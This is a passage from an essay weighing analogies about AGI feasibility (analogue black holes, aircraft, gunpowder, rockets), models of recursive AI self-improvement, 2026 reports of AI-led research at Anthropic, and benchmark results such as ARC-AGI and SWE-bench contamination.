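| | If *X* is true | If *X* is false |
|---|---|---|
| The effect appears in the source | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| The effect occurs in the target | 0.8 | 0.2 |

1. Before the experiment, the probability of the effect in the target is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.
2. The probability of seeing the effect in the source is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6.
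3. Suppose the experimenters see it. By Bayes' rule, the probability of *X* rises to 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75.
4. The probability of the effect in the target rises to 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65.

If the experimenters had found nothing, the probability of *X* would have fallen to 0.125 and that of the target effect to 0.275. The experiment could therefore have counted for or against both, unlike a success that somebody picked out of history afterwards.

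Repeating the experiment in other materials helps less and less. If each new material has the same probabilities, and the results depend on one another only through *X*, the figures are:

| Successful source systems | Probability of *X* | Probability of the target effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| No limit | approaches 1 | approaches 0.80 |

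Dardashti and colleagues prove that there is always a ceiling of this kind. The most that any number of source systems can add is

(1 − P(*X*)) × (P(target effect | *X*) − P(target effect | not *X*))

which here is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Even complete certainty about *X* leaves other ways for the prediction about the target to fail. They also prove that, if *X* starts out more likely than not, a source teaches you less about the target the more confident you already were in your model of the source. A success in liquid helium-3, whose physics is less well understood, would therefore be more informative than one in a condensate, other things being equal.

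### Whether this assumes what is in question

Crowther and colleagues think the procedure begs the question. The experiments can show that anything Hawking's framework correctly describes will radiate, but no measurement of a fluid addresses whether the framework correctly describes black holes, which is what physicists want to know.

They compare this case with a pendulum and an electrical circuit, which obey equations of the same form, so you can learn about resonance in one by experimenting on the other. Physicists know this because they have examined both, but they have not been able to examine a black hole in the same way. Crowther and colleagues find it absurd that enough laboratory work could make us more and more certain about black holes "without ever looking at a black hole". They ask why anyone should connect *X* with black holes at all.

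In the numerical example, if *X* does not govern the target, the probability of the target effect stays at 0.5 whatever happens in the source. You may of course be unsure whether it does. Let *q* be the probability that it does. After one successful experiment, the probability of the target effect is

0.5 + 0.15*q*

If *q* is 0.9, this is 0.635. If *q* is 0.1, it is 0.515, and even unlimited successes would raise it only to 0.53. The experiments leave *q* unchanged because the source would behave the same way whether or not *X* also governed the target, so support for the connection has to come from other evidence.

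In the case of black holes, the available support is not very strong. Nappo and Cangiotti (2022), in *What is so special about analogue simulations?*, note that Unruh and Schützhold's result depends on conditions that black holes may not meet, such as that the waves start out in their lowest energy state. Unruh and Schützhold themselves described exceptions that "do not appear to be unphysical or artificial". So Dardashti and his co-authors seem too generous when they suggest that a rational person would give *X* a probability above one half.

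Nappo and Cangiotti reject the charge of circularity. Galileo had no independent proof that light behaves on the Moon as it does on Earth, yet his observations still supported his conclusion about lunar mountains. An inductive argument can rely on an unproved assumption if the assumption has some chance of being true and we are no more confident in the conclusion than the assumption allows. They treat dumb holes like drug tests on mice, which provide limited but real evidence about people.

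Crowther and colleagues also give an example about minds. A functionalist, who thinks the right organisation is enough for consciousness, gives that thesis a probability of 0.75, while a dualist gives it 0.01. If each observation of a conscious human raised both probabilities, thousands of observations might persuade the dualist that a suitably organised system of a very different kind, such as the whole population of China, is conscious too. The dualist would rightly object that observing humans is irrelevant to whether such a system is conscious.

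The dualist is right, and this is consistent with the Bayesian model. Functionalists and dualists both expect humans to be conscious, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and neither probability should change. The fluid experiments are different, because a physicist who thinks that short-wavelength physics matters has some reason to expect the sound not to appear. Crowther and her co-authors are right that laboratory work cannot establish the connection with black holes. But they go too far in denying that it can confirm anything, because even a possible connection allows a small increase in probability, as they partly concede.

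### Aircraft, brains and phase transitions

Aircraft can count as evidence about AGI only if some condition governs both. Kokotajlo's argument suggests one such condition, that engineers with enough of the key resource can reproduce a natural ability without understanding how nature does it. The success of aircraft is a poor test of this condition, partly because everybody already knows about it. The theory of lift also predicts that aircraft will fly whether or not the condition holds, so their flight adds little support for it.

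Kokotajlo wanted a study of other attempts to copy natural abilities, which could provide new evidence about the condition. If most of those attempts had succeeded soon after the key resource became available, the condition would become more probable, but it still might not apply to AI. The best evidence that it does would be a record of AI problems in which extra computing power had made up for missing knowledge. Such a record would be relevant to AGI even without the aircraft analogy.

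The same applies to Brooks's comparison with an aeroplane that cannot reach the Moon. It counts against present methods only if they depend on something that runs out before they reach general intelligence, as wings depend on air. Studying aeroplanes would not show whether present methods have such a limit.

With brains, the condition might be that general intelligence depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of. Human intelligence can't test this, because people on both sides expect humans to be intelligent. Human consciousness can't test functionalism for the same reason. A more informative experiment would replace part of a brain with an electronic device that did the same calculations. If the person could think as well as before, that would be some evidence that the material doesn't matter. A failure might be evidence that it does, if engineers could rule out a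 faulty device.

The claim that AGI can be achieved through incremental progress requires a stronger condition, that the brain's generality comes mainly from a large amount of learning by a method like those used in AI. Neuroscientists could support or undermine this condition by finding out how the brain learns, but counting its neurons would not settle whether it holds.

Phase transitions have the clearest standard, because physicists know what it takes for very different materials to change in the same way. As a fluid approaches its critical point, the temperature *T*₀ at which liquid and vapour become indistinguishable, the difference between their densities shrinks in proportion to

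(*T*₀ − *T*)^β

where β is about 0.33. Certain magnets lose their magnetism with the same exponent as they warm up. Physicists say that the fluid and the magnet belong to the same universality class. They have measured the exponents in both and have a theory of why the atomic details make no difference.

Someone who claims that neural networks undergo phase transitions could look for similar laws in networks of different sizes. Finding one would be much better evidence than a graph that happens to bend sharply, but it would support a prediction only about the quantity the researchers measured. It would not show that a network will become intelligent, because abrupt changes also occur in systems without intelligence, such as freezing water.

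### Larger models of the same family

AI researchers often predict a large model's performance from smaller models with the same basic design and similar training. This is also an inference from one system to another, but it has much better support because the developers chose, and therefore know, many of the conditions that the models share. In the earlier calculation, *q* might be 0.95 instead of 0.1.

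Suppose three models in a family, each ten times as large as the last, make errors on 16%, 8% and 4% of a set of questions. You predict that the next will make errors on 2%. Training and testing that model gives you new evidence, and an error rate of 3.9% would count against your rule. Scientists cannot check a prediction about a black hole in this way. Crowther and her co-authors accept that a model can confirm a claim about its target when scientists can compare the two, so their objection does not apply to predictions like yours.

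Even within one family of models, however, a trend may not continue in a straight line. Wei and colleagues discussed three models' scores in three-digit addition. If each doubling in size had kept adding the same number of percentage points as it did between the two smaller models, the largest would have got about a third of the answers right. It got more than twice that many right. A trend can also flatten. And if developers run out of suitable data, the larger model no longer shares all the conditions that made the smaller ones a good guide.

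A successful extrapolation predicts how a larger model will do on the questions used, but this is evidence about AGI only if doing well on those questions is connected with general intelligence. A longer run of accurate predictions cannot establish that connection, just as more experiments on fluids cannot establish that black holes obey the same rules.

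## Whether the barrier in the comparison exists in AI

In 2021 the economist Daron Acemoglu wrote in the *Washington Post* that people should deal with the harm AI already does and stop worrying about "evil super-intelligence". Scott Alexander replied with a parallel argument on his blog Astral Codex Ten, in *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* He imagined somebody saying that climate change already contributes to hurricanes and wildfires, so nobody needs to worry about it causing famines by 2100.

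A reader, Eugene Norman, objected that the analogy to climate change was bad because future climate change is the same process as present climate change, only further along, whereas narrow AI need not lead to superintelligence. Norman was sure that it would not, because nothing in the algorithms could become self-aware. Alexander published the objection and his own replies in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI*.

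Norman found a real difference, but it does not undermine Alexander's use of the comparison. Alexander was attacking the inference from "dangerous now" to "not dangerous later", which the climate case shows to be unreliable. Another reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that Norman might be right about AI, but that Acemoglu's article did not argue for any such difference. The objection would have been much more damaging if Alexander had used the climate as evidence that present AI will turn into something more powerful, because physicists know why more carbon dioxide causes more warming, and nobody has a comparable law for AI.

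When Alexander did argue that AI would develop continuously, his reasons concerned AI and brains. He distinguished a trained program from the learning algorithm that produces it. A formula that scores prisoners for parole will never play chess, but the algorithm that DeepMind's AlphaZero used to learn Go also learned chess and the Japanese game shogi. He expected researchers to keep widening the range of things such algorithms could learn. He also thought that human brains were much larger but otherwise very similar to rat brains, except in motivation and attention, which he thought most likely to need "real paradigm-shifting advances". He and Norman therefore disagreed about whether a barrier stands between present AI and AGI, and the climate is irrelevant to that question.

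### Gunpowder and the atomic bomb

Another reader, Dionysus, imagined an engineer in Constantinople in 1400. The engineer notices that gunpowder weapons keep improving, warns that they will one day destroy whole cities, and proposes a Gunpowder Safety Committee. He is roughly right about the danger, but his committee could do nothing useful about nuclear weapons, because nobody had discovered uranium or knew what an isotope was.

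Dionysus was arguing that early work on AI safety is pointless, but the comparison also assumes that AGI is as far from present methods as fission is from a cannon. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten noticed this and suggested that the real disagreement was over whether the methods of 2021 could scale all the way to AGI. Another commenter, who had done some AI research at university, thought they could not. Current learning algorithms, this commenter said, relied on brute force, learned in a very specific way and needed a lot of tuning by people. The commenter compared them to a compressed tube of gunpowder, which will never get anyone to space, but admitted that nobody could prove they would not scale to AGI.

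Alexander complained that these arguments amount to saying we should worry about AI if it is like the cases where worry was justified, and not if it is like the others. He is right, and the same objection applies to analogies about feasibility. Someone who compares AI to gunpowder has assumed a barrier and still has to show that AI faces one.

### How we know about the barriers in physics

Physicists can show why better gunpowder never becomes an atomic bomb. Burning gunpowder rearranges the bonds between atoms, while fission splits their nuclei. A kilogram of uranium that fissions completely releases roughly 20 million times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT, and no improvement in chemistry could close that gap.

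Even so, the barrier depends on how you state the goal. The engineer in Constantinople predicted weapons that could blow up a city, and enough ordinary explosive can do that. In 1917 a ship carrying nearly 3,000 tonnes of explosives blew up in the harbour at Halifax, Canada, and flattened much of the city. You need fission only if you want to do such damage with a bomb that one aircraft can carry. The definition of AGI matters in the same way. An enormous, wasteful system would fall short only for people who, like Krakauer and his co-authors, think intelligence means doing more with less.

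For aircraft, the barrier follows from the equation for lift, which gives practically zero at any speed once there is no air.

The planets in Brooks's analogy present a different kind of barrier. The speed a rocket needs for a low orbit is

*v* = √(*GM*/*R*)

where *M* is the planet's mass and *R* its radius, so at a fixed density *v* grows in proportion to *R*. Because the rocket equation has *v* in an exponent, doubling the planet's diameter squares the ratio of the rocket's mass at launch to its mass in orbit. Even with a good hydrogen engine, the share of the rocket that reaches orbit shrinks quickly:

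| Diameter of planet | Orbital speed (km/s) | Mass at launch / mass in orbit | Share of launch mass that reaches orbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as Earth | 7.9 | 6 | 17% |
| Twice Earth's | 15.8 | 36 | 2.8% |
| Four times Earth's | 31.6 | 1,300 | 0.08% |

The engines, tanks and crew all have to fit into the share in the last column. Engineers can drop empty tanks on the way up, so none of these journeys is impossible, but the weight needed at launch rises extremely fast. By the same equation, if exhaust leaves the tube of gunpowder at about 0.8 kilometres per second, the tube has to weigh about 19,000 times as much at launch as in orbit, even on Earth.

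A wing gets no lift in space at any speed, but more fuel always takes a rocket at least a little further. Critics of present AI methods usually mean that these methods are like the wing. Evidence that progress is getting more expensive would show only that they are like the rocket, which keeps gaining from extra fuel but needs more of it for each gain.

Intuition can also put a barrier in the wrong place, even for something as familiar as a tower. Another comment that Alexander published describes a Stone Age man who sees a vision of the Burj Dubai, the tallest building in the world, and hopes to match it by piling up rocks. The comment correctly says that rock does not have the right material properties. A slender stack of stones would fail because it cannot resist bending in the wind, not because the bottom stones would be crushed, as most people would guess. Granite can bear about 200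 megapascals, so a straight granite column would have to be about 7.5 kilometres high before its own weight crushed the base, and the Burj Dubai is only 828 metres high. You need some mechanics to know that bending would bring the stack down at a much lower height.

To calculate a barrier for AI in this way, somebody would have to know what general intelligence requires and how much of it present methods can supply. Nobody knows that yet, as Brooks admits.

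### Six comparisons side by side

The four questions about relevance, put to the main comparisons in this debate, give the following answers:

| Comparison | Barrier or threshold in the source | How we know about it | Proposed counterpart in AI | Difference most likely to break it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing a tree to reach the Moon | The tree ends | Measurement: the tallest trees are under 120 metres | Digital programs cannot tell the essential from the incidental | Later systems may not share the limits of programs from the 1960s |
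| A skyscraper that flies | Height produces no lift | Theory of lift | Training towards a fixed objective cannot create new explanations | Training can change how a network works, while a new storey only adds height |
| Aircraft and rocket | Wings and aircraft engines need air | Theory of lift, chemistry of combustion | Brooks does not name one | Present systems may become parts of the final one |
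| Gunpowder and atomic bomb | Chemical reactions release too little energy | Measured energies of both reactions | Learning that relies on brute force and tuning | AI may help to design its successor |
| Bird and aircraft | Enough engine power for the weight | Theory of lift, records of engines | Large enough networks, trained for long enough | More computing power may not make up for missing knowledge |
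| Phase transition | A critical temperature or size | Theory, and measurements of the material | A level of training at which abilities appear | The abilities that appear may have little to do with general intelligence |

The answers in the third column come from physics and engineering. Most of those in the fourth are conjectures by people who made the comparison or who support it. The phase transition comparison has the most support, because researchers have found turning points in real networks, but only for particular abilities. The quantities in the bird and aircraft comparison can at least be measured, although nobody knows what values would be enough.

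An unproved barrier may still exist in AI. But the Moon comparison doesn't justify a critic's confidence that it does, because we can calculate what is missing only in the Moon case. Defenders have the same problem with their thresholds.

Present systems may turn out to be parts of an AGI, and they may help people find whatever is missing. These two differences, both listed in the last column, would weaken several of the critics' comparisons.

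### Whether present systems could be parts of an AGI

Someone at the top of a tree has nothing useful for a journey to the Moon, but the reader who answered Brooks with the example of organic chemistry expected AI research to produce useful fragments of minds along the way. In 1828 the chemist Friedrich Wöhler made urea, which occurs in urine, without using an animal. Chemists went on to make increasingly complicated molecules, and in 1972, after more than a decade of work, the teams of Robert Woodward and Albert Eschenmoser completed a synthesis of vitamin B12.

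In chemistry, early results help with later ones because one molecule can be the raw material for the next, and a reaction that works on one compound often works on others.

If AI research is like this, critics can be right that present methods are not enough for AGI but wrong that progress so far has brought it no nearer. For example, an AGI might need a language system, a memory, a planner and a fourth part that nobody has thought of, and present methods might only ever supply the first three. Goertzel accepts something like this for language models. Even in Brooks's comparison, rocket engineers made good use of light alloys and wind tunnels.

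But useful intermediate results do not show that an approach will reach its goal. Alchemists who wanted to turn lead into gold improved distillation and learned to make strong acids, and chemists still use both. Neither was a step towards making gold from lead, which took nuclear physics. The reader who proposed organic chemistry partly anticipated this problem, warning that such results could also encourage people to build longer ladders.

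Better evidence would be that researchers keep reusing the same parts in more general systems. Alexander thought this was happening in 2021, when OpenAI's programs could write essays, compose music and make pictures. He said OpenAI had not needed a separate amazing team for each, because it had trained the same kind of learning system on different data. A commenter with experience of AI start-ups replied that cleaning up the data took over 90% of the work, and that people built a lot of their own knowledge of the problem into the system as they did it.

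A single language model that can handle verse, tax law and computer code is a better example of reuse, because nobody has to rebuild it for each task. It is some evidence that language models could be part of something more general, but much weaker evidence about the fourth part. The comment about the Burj Dubai illustrates this. The tower depended on steel, but the chemistry of iron ore must have seemed unrelated to building towers.

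### Whether AI could help find what is missing

One commenter thought the gunpowder analogy left out recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help create better AI systems. A big pile of gunpowder will not invent a fission bomb, but a sophisticated enough neural network might invent a better network. The commenter added that this would not be enough for AGI by itself.

Someone who makes this reply to Dionysus accepts that AGI needs a new principle but denies that people have to be the ones who find it. If a system of the current type found it, the incremental claim that AGI needs no new principle would still be false, but critics would also be wrong to call current methods a dead end.

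Deutsch would probably object that if AI systems lack the ability to create new explanations, they could not come up with the new explanation that AGI needs. So the kind of research AI systems can do matters, as well as the amount.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that almost any technology has contributed to its own improvement. Miners have used gunpowder to dig out metal, some of which went into guns, and engineers use computers to design computers. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong this feedback would have to be for AI progress to keep accelerating without any growth in human labour or computing power.

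In their model, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems help to find better algorithms. The strength of this loop is a product of three elasticities, each of which gives the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%:

*k* = (response of algorithms to research effort) × (response of research effort to AI capability) × (response of AI capability to better algorithms)

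If *k* is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself. The calculation with real figures goes like this:

1. Research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year, so the first term is about 1.
2. The third term is about 6.5, if you measure capability by the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests.
3. So the middle term has to be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each extra point on the index would have to add about 15% to research effort.
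4. Staff at the AI company Anthropic reported that its Claude models made them about four times as productive. Capability rose by 16 points over roughly the period in question, and the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09, so each point added about 9%.

These figures put *k* at about 0.56. As with the neutrons in Turing's atomic pile, an initial gain would lead to smaller and smaller further gains, for a total of 1 / (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 times the original gain. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make *k* lower, but also that the feedback has been getting stronger.

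Several things could keep it below the threshold. One is that AI speeds up only part of the work. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times as fast, the whole job still takes 55% as long as before, and even instant coding would only halve it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic ran into this problem when people could not review code as fast as Claude produced it. Another is that some improvements have a low ceiling. Software that already runs at 50% of the maximum possible efficiency can at most become twice as efficient.

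Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help with AI research, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. AI systems could get rapidly better at improving algorithms, where results are easy to check, while improving much more slowly elsewhere. That acceleration would be self-sustaining but would not necessarily lead to AGI.

### A loop that stops at the barrier

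Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, uses a similar threshold, which he calls a reproduction number:

reproduction number = *χa* / *σ*

Here *a* is how much an improvement in AI could add to later research, *χ* is the fraction of this that survives the building and testing of a new system, and *σ* is how quickly further progress gets harder. Improvements build on one another if the number is above 1, and their effects fade if it is below 1. In the simplest version of the model, spending more money or hiring more researchers speeds up progress without changing this number. Burtsev concludes that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that AI has crossed the threshold.

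His model also shows how self-improvement might run out. Let *x* be AI's progress from today's systems (0) to the limit of the present research paradigm (1). In his main illustration, *σ* is 2/(1 − *x*), so progress gets harder as AI approaches the limit. If *χa* stays at 3, the reproduction number falls from 1.5 today to 1 a third of the way to the limit, and to 0.75 halfway there. Improvements therefore stop amplifying one another long before the limit, although a major scientific advance could move the limit further away.

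Burtsev puts AGI at 0.5 but says this value is only illustrative. Brooks and Deutsch would put it somewhere beyond 1, the limit of what present methods can do. The model can describe how fast AI systems approach that limit, but it doesn't determine whether AGI lies beyond it.

### What AI contributed to AI research in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude either led or did large parts under close direction.

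Anthropic had not reached full autonomy in any area it measured. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that full autonomy would require an AI system to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that there is no standard method for such measurements, and that using AI systems to evaluate work done by AI carries risks.

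AI may lead a large share of the work without making progress much faster, and estimates of the speed-up changed quickly. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that in September, in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

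In November METR, an outside group that evaluates AI systems, reached a higher figure after examining internal data at Anthropic. According to thezvi, METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own work probably accounted for most of the acceleration. This was more acceleration than METR's team had expected. Part of the evidence comes from models that Anthropic has not released, so outsiders cannot check it.

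METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also warns that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

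Gunpowder never did anything like this, so the comparison is now clearly misleading about how AI develops. But a doubled pace does not show that the acceleration sustains itself. In the model with the three elasticities, a *k* of only 0.5 would double the effect of other improvements, since 1 / (1 − 0.5) is 2. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, warned that extreme scenarios might be difficult to detect or to rule out in advance.

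The doubled pace is also weak evidence about the barrier that critics have in mind. Progress would be faster if there were no barrier, but also if AI were helping people approach one more quickly. Evidence about the quality of AI's research ideas is more relevant. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of decisions that Claude and human researchers made about AI research. Claude models released in 2025 did better than the humans 50% of the time, and a newer model did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Critics who thought that AI could only carry out instructions should take this result seriously, because choosing well among possible next steps is part of research, though it is still a long way from inventing a new principle.

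A much stronger test would be whether an AI system invents a way of learning as new as the transformer was in 2017, without a person setting the problem. If one did, and the method removed a limitation that critics had called fundamental, gunpowder's inability to do the same would hardly matter. If AI systems did nearly all the routine work of AI research for years without producing such an idea, Deutsch's claim that they lack something essential would look much more likely.

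## What AI progress has shown about the predicted barriers

Critics of AI have been naming tasks that machines would fail at since the 1960s, and enough time has passed to check some of their predictions. A prediction of this kind combines two claims:

1. The task requires a certain ability.
2. Present methods cannot give a machine that ability.

If present methods produce a machine that does the task, at least one of the claims is false. Success does not show which one, so critics and defenders have often drawn different conclusions from the same result.

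### Chess and table tennis

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Dreyfus wrote that "still no chess program can play even amateur chess". He thought good players use marginal awareness, which he said digital programs lacked, to zero in on a promising part of the board before counting through possible moves. In his view, a program could only count, and chess has far too many possible games for that.

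On its own, Dreyfus's sentence describes the programs of 1965, and he later insisted that was all he meant. His critics thought he was also making a prediction. In a 1968 draft memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, the MIT AI researcher Seymour Papert attributes to Dreyfus the view that machines would not get much further at chess, translation or recognising faces, and that it "borders on self-delusion" to think otherwise.

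In 1967 Dreyfus lost to Mac Hack, a chess program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT. Papert reported with some relish that the program had won "effortlessly" while Dreyfus's latest paper was still in press. The game was good evidence that the limit on chess programs was higher than Dreyfus seemed to think, though one game against an amateur showed nothing about grandmasters. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining about 200 million positions a second.

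A machine can play championship chess without zeroing in as people do, so the first claim was false. The second may still have been true, since Deep Blue could only play chess. Herbert Simon's 1957 prediction that a computer would be world champion within ten years was also wrong, as it took forty.

After that, few people treated chess as a sign of general intelligence. Nguyen (2026) notes in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that what counted as intelligence shifted as systems succeeded at tasks that had once been difficult. Defenders of AI often call this moving the goalposts. A critic can fairly drop a task that turns out not to need the ability in question, but one who has done so several times should be less confident about the next task.

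Papert's best objection was that Dreyfus never considered the size of computers. Even if the machines of the 1950s had failed because the tasks were beyond them, a machine with a million times the capacity might do better. He was largely right about chess. Papert also mocked Dreyfus for arguing in a philosophy journal that a computer could not move a mechanical arm fast enough to play table tennis, which Papert considered a routine engineering problem. In 2024 a Google DeepMind robot won 13 of its 29 table tennis matches against people and beat every beginner it played.

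Papert was less convincing when he explained why outsiders thought AI had stagnated. He wrote that the first aviators built and flew whole aeroplanes, while the engineers working on supersonic airliners could do neither. He thought AI had matured in the same way, so people who looked only for finished intelligent machines would miss the progress. But a stalled field could also produce plenty of specialised work. Papert also asked how much progress would refute Dreyfus, and a figure agreed in advance would have been more useful than the comparison with aviation.

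### What text can teach

Yann LeCun made a more precise prediction in January 2022, on Lex Fridman's podcast. If you put an object on a table and push the table, the object moves too. LeCun said that no text explains this, so a machine that learned only from text would never know it, even a "GPT-5000". Within about a year, people who asked ChatGPT about his example were getting the right answer.

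LeCun named the barrier and said what it would prevent, so this counts against his prediction. Text probably contains more physics than he thought, because people often write about trays, carts and spilled coffee, even if they seldom explain why things on a table move with it. But his remark also put the example into text, so it would be better to repeat the test with new examples of the same sort.

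Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* describes similar cases. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus noticed that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not say how many trophies are on a table if you put down two and then add another, but GPT-4 could. In 2023 the psychologist Steven Pinker pointed out that models at the time could not work out that somebody alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that they would improve exponentially. Alexander concludes that nobody has a compelling reason to expect progress to level off at any particular point, such as just below human ability.

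These cases are weaker than LeCun's because Marcus and Pinker gave examples of unreliable reasoning, and a developer can fix a published example without making a model's reasoning reliable. Alexander also chose cases in which sceptics had been wrong. A fair reference class would include the sceptical predictions that came true.

LeCun still thinks that merely scaling language models will not lead to human-level AI. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* reports that he said this before leaving Meta. His company, AMI Labs, is working on "world models", which learn from sights and sounds as well as words and predict the results of a machine's actions. A robot using V-JEPA 2, one of Meta's world models, moved objects it had not seen before.

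The article uses driving to illustrate the remaining problem. Its author learned to drive in about 50 supervised hours. Waymo's driverless system has driven more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation. A language model that has read every driving manual still cannot drive. This suggests testing LeCun's present view by whether a system based on a language model can learn a new physical skill from about as much practice as a person needs, which would be a better test than the object on the table.

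### Puzzles that memory should not solve

The AI researcher François Chollet set out to design a test where memorised skill would not help. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", roughly how well a system turns limited knowledge and experience into new skills. By this definition, a program that becomes good at chess by playing millions of games may be very skilled without being very intelligent.

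Each puzzle in his test, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. The rule changes from puzzle to puzzle, so remembering old solutions should help very little.

For several years, this looked like a real barrier. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and the far more capable GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. Then, in December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's o3, which reasoned at length before answering, scored about 76%. Two harder versions of the test followed, and scores rose even faster:

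| Test | Early best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 92.5%, verified (July 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% (at release in March 2026, as later rescored) | 62.7%, standard setup (September 2026) |

ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* says that the first two versions of ARC-AGI measured "passive fluid intelligence", while the third challenges AI agents to adapt as they go. In ARC-AGI-3, an agent plays unfamiliar games without instructions. It has to explore each game and infer the rules and the goal before it can plan effectively (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*).

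Progress on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark was sudden. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, and its GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

Astra also got a much higher score, 99.9%, with a different harness, which is the software connecting a model to the test. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness lets the model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The other harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The run with this harness cost $19,000 instead of $26,000.

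The difference is a bit like playing a long game normally versus playing it with amnesia and notes to yourself. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that similar changes tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that its standard approach leaves out such settings to keep comparisons between companies fair.

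ARC Prize is right about how to compare models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's earlier coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the standard harness. The proper comparison is Astra's 62.7% with Sol's 7.8%. But the 99.9% score also matters when judging whether a barrier exists, because a critic who says that no system of this type can do the task has to consider the best system anyone has built.

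Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize found it turned the games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to describe them. Many critics think AI needs an explicit model of how the world works, and a model of a very small world appeared in Astra's working. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize calls the result "effectively" human parity on the benchmark. ARC Prize nevertheless said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop said the evidence for AGI was still lacking.

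That caution seems right, because companies can train models on thousands of similar puzzles, and a game with a few fixed rules is much simpler than an unfamiliar job. Still, the scores are strong evidence against the view that present systems can only repeat what they have memorised. Newer models have appeared since. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 now leads a different index, which combines many tests.

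In *Maybe a slight tweak to the LLM architecture*, a forum discussion, one participant challenged sceptics to design a test that AI would not pass until somebody made a crucial innovation. The participant said that people kept trying to design such tests, and AI kept passing them within a year or so. Another replied that the tests were too easy to mark and too close to what language models already did, and suggested having models play new board or computer games instead. ARC-AGI-3 is fairly close to that suggestion.

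### How far to trust the scores

Landgrebe and Smith, who argue that AGI is mathematically impossible, think that the rising scores are weak evidence of general intelligence. One of their main examples is SWE-bench Verified, which uses real programming problems from public software projects. The best systems scored about 80%, but OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026 after finding that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions, presumably because these were in their training data.

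This contamination can make a high score much weaker evidence against a barrier. Suppose, for illustration, that a system has a 70% chance of scoring high on a clean test if there is no barrier and a 5% chance if there is one. The likelihood ratio is 14, which is strong evidence against the barrier. If the answers have leaked, those chances might be 90% and 60%, and the ratio falls to 1.5.

OpenAI also examined 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. Such tests make a system look worse than it is, so they don't support Landgrebe and Smith, who present the flaws as another reason to doubt the scores. The 82 flawed problems are about 16% of the 500 problems in the set. If nobody could solve those 82 fairly, a system that had not seen the answers could score at most about 84%,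 and a higher score would be a sign of leaked answers.

A later test, SWE-bench Pro, included private code that models were unlikely to have seen. Leading models scored about 23% on it at release, while comparable models scored over 70% on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the new problems were also longer and harder, so leaked answers explain only part of the difference.

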